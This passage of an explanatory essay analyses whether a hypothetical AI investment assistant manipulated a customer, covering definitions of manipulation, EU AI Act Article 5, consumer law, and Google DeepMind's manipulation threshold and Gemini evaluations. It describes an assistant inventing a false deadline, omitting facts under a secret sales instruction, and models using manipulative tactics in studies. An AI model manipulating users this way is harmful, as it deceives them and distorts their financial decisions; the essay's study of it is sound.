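Each of the three accounts answers a different question, so it is more useful to choose the one that suits the decision at hand than to take a majority vote, which would find manipulation in all three cases. A customer who wants her money back has most use for the reason-based verdict, because it concerns how the attempt affected her decision. An engineer deciding whether to retrain the assistant or just filter out invented deadlines needs to know about intent. Someone deciding what the company should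 disclose needs to know what users were unaware of.

### When the answer is "undetermined"

"Undetermined" is the right verdict when missing evidence could change the answer and nobody can obtain it. Suppose the company has deleted the assistant's instructions and retired the model, leaving only a transcript with five true facts in favour of the risky fund. An assistant secretly promoting the fund could have written it, but so could an honest, careless one. The verdict is also right when the case depends on one ambiguous sentence that trained readers still disagree about after discussing it.

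That verdict is wrong when the facts are clear and only the definitions conflict. The open guilt trip, for example, is manipulation under two of the definitions but not the third, and an investigator can report that.

One gap in the evidence also shouldn't make the whole case undetermined. If the company's records show that the offer never had a deadline, the investigator can report that the assistant pressed her with a false deadline, that its intent is undetermined, and that nobody can tell whether she would have bought the fund anyway. If the evidence is missing because the company destroyed it, a regulator could reasonably hold that against the company, since otherwise companies could protect themselves by deleting their logs.

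### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. A regulator has to show more than any of the philosophical accounts would require:

| What the regulator must show | Possible evidence in the investment case |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | An invented deadline, or omissions that disappear in reruns without the instruction |
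| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | The instruction, and the facts missing from the conversation |
| This causes people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | The experiment comparing manipulation with an open argument |
| The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be | How much of her savings she invested, and whether she could afford to lose it |

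The article's requirement about decisions raises the same problem as the user's own question, because the figures of 30% and 20% can't prove that manipulation changed her decision. But the article also covers groups of people. If the open argument is the right comparison, the figures show that manipulation changed the decisions of at least 10 customers in every 100. A regulator may therefore have an easier case about the assistant than the user has about her purchase.

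The word "purposefully" is open to interpretation. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, a commentary on a draft of the law, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) proposed interpreting it through incentives, intent and covertness, using Ashton's conditions for intent. Their test would flag an assistant that gains from a sale, intends to make it and hides its methods. It would miss an open guilt trip, and they acknowledge that covertness is only a proxy for manipulation.

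Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, a practice is banned only if it meets all the relevant conditions in Article 5. The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and helps people weigh the information. The guidelines also recognise that a system can use manipulative techniques its provider never intended, such as those learned from training data. On that reading, the copied deadline could fall under the ban if it caused enough harm, although an intent-based account would not judge the assistant manipulative.

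Franklin and colleagues also proposed defining an informed decision as one made by a person who has accurate information, understands it, is free from manipulation, and understands how the AI is influencing them. The last condition is useful because it rules out decisions influenced by a secret sponsor. But requiring freedom from manipulation makes the definition partly circular, because they also use impaired decisions to help identify manipulation.

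They made two other proposals that would have widened the law. The first was to cover changes in preferences, since an AI could change what someone wants long before she acts on it. The adopted article refers to behaviour and decisions, so a user whose estimate rises to 80% but who buys nothing may fall outside it. The second was to protect a person's whole psychological profile. The draft they discussed prohibited exploiting known or predicted personality traits, but the adopted ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers only age, disability and a person's social or economic situation. An assistant that targeted anxious customers would probably be prohibited only if it fell under the ban on manipulative techniques.

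Significant harm may be the hardest condition to meet. Losing a small investment probably wouldn't qualify, while losing an emergency fund might. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, which would matter if the assistant had millions of customers.

The EU's consumer law may be easier to use. Its directive on unfair commercial practices covers businesses that leave out material information or fail to make a commercial purpose clear, if this is likely to change what an average consumer decides to buy. It doesn't require significant harm, and its test is the average consumer, so nobody has to work out what this woman would have done.

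### The Code of Practice and Google DeepMind's threshold

The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, asks developers of the most advanced models to assess whether those models could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. A sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, accordingly lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. An investment company that uses someone else's model would normally fall outside the code, and one customer's conversation would be at most a small piece of evidence about the model.

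Developers' own thresholds also concern what a model could do on a large scale. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", in a way that could reasonably be expected to add harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The company describes the level as exploratory and may change it substantially.

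An earlier alert threshold is supposed to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. Google DeepMind can still release a model that has reached the critical level if it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and it may consider whether rival models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards.

The framework has two gaps that matter for a case like the investment assistant. First, it classifies manipulation as misuse, meaning that someone uses the model to cause harm. This describes a company that gives its model a secret sales instruction, but it doesn't fit well when a model has learned to manipulate from user feedback. Second, the lower "tracked" levels that version 3.1 introduced for significant but not severe harm don't cover manipulation, though they do cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and a model's ability to evade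 oversight. An assistant might therefore cost thousands of people their savings without coming near any threshold in the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies the critical level, which was worded the same way in the previous version. In a study of 610 people in Britain, some talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was told to persuade. On most measures, both models changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did, but the two models did not differ significantly. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the critical level or come near the alert threshold.

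The decision rested mainly on efficacy, because the critical level concerns what a model can achieve. This is consistent with the framework, but it means that using more manipulative tactics can't put a model over the threshold unless the model also changes more minds. Someone concerned about process harm would treat the increase in these tactics as a problem in itself, and Google DeepMind did say it would monitor the increase and explore further safeguards.

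Neither the framework nor the Gemini 3 Pro report gives a figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't check how far below it the model was. Petition signatures and small donations are also weak evidence about harm on a severe scale, so the company has to use its own judgement to infer one from the other. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, considers the latest version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

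Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers a newer model, has a separate section on harmful manipulation that includes independent external testing. Its executive summary, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, lists three capability levels that the company can't rule out the model approaching without safeguards, which concern cyberattacks, biological risks and the ability to evade oversight. Manipulation isn't on that list, which suggests that the model stayed further from the manipulation threshold.

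Other developers use similar categories. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside cybersecurity and weapons risks. A model below such a threshold can still manipulate a particular customer, because the threshold concerns severe harm across many people. To answer her complaint, the investment company would therefore have to examine its own instructions and her conversation, not just point to the model's safety report.
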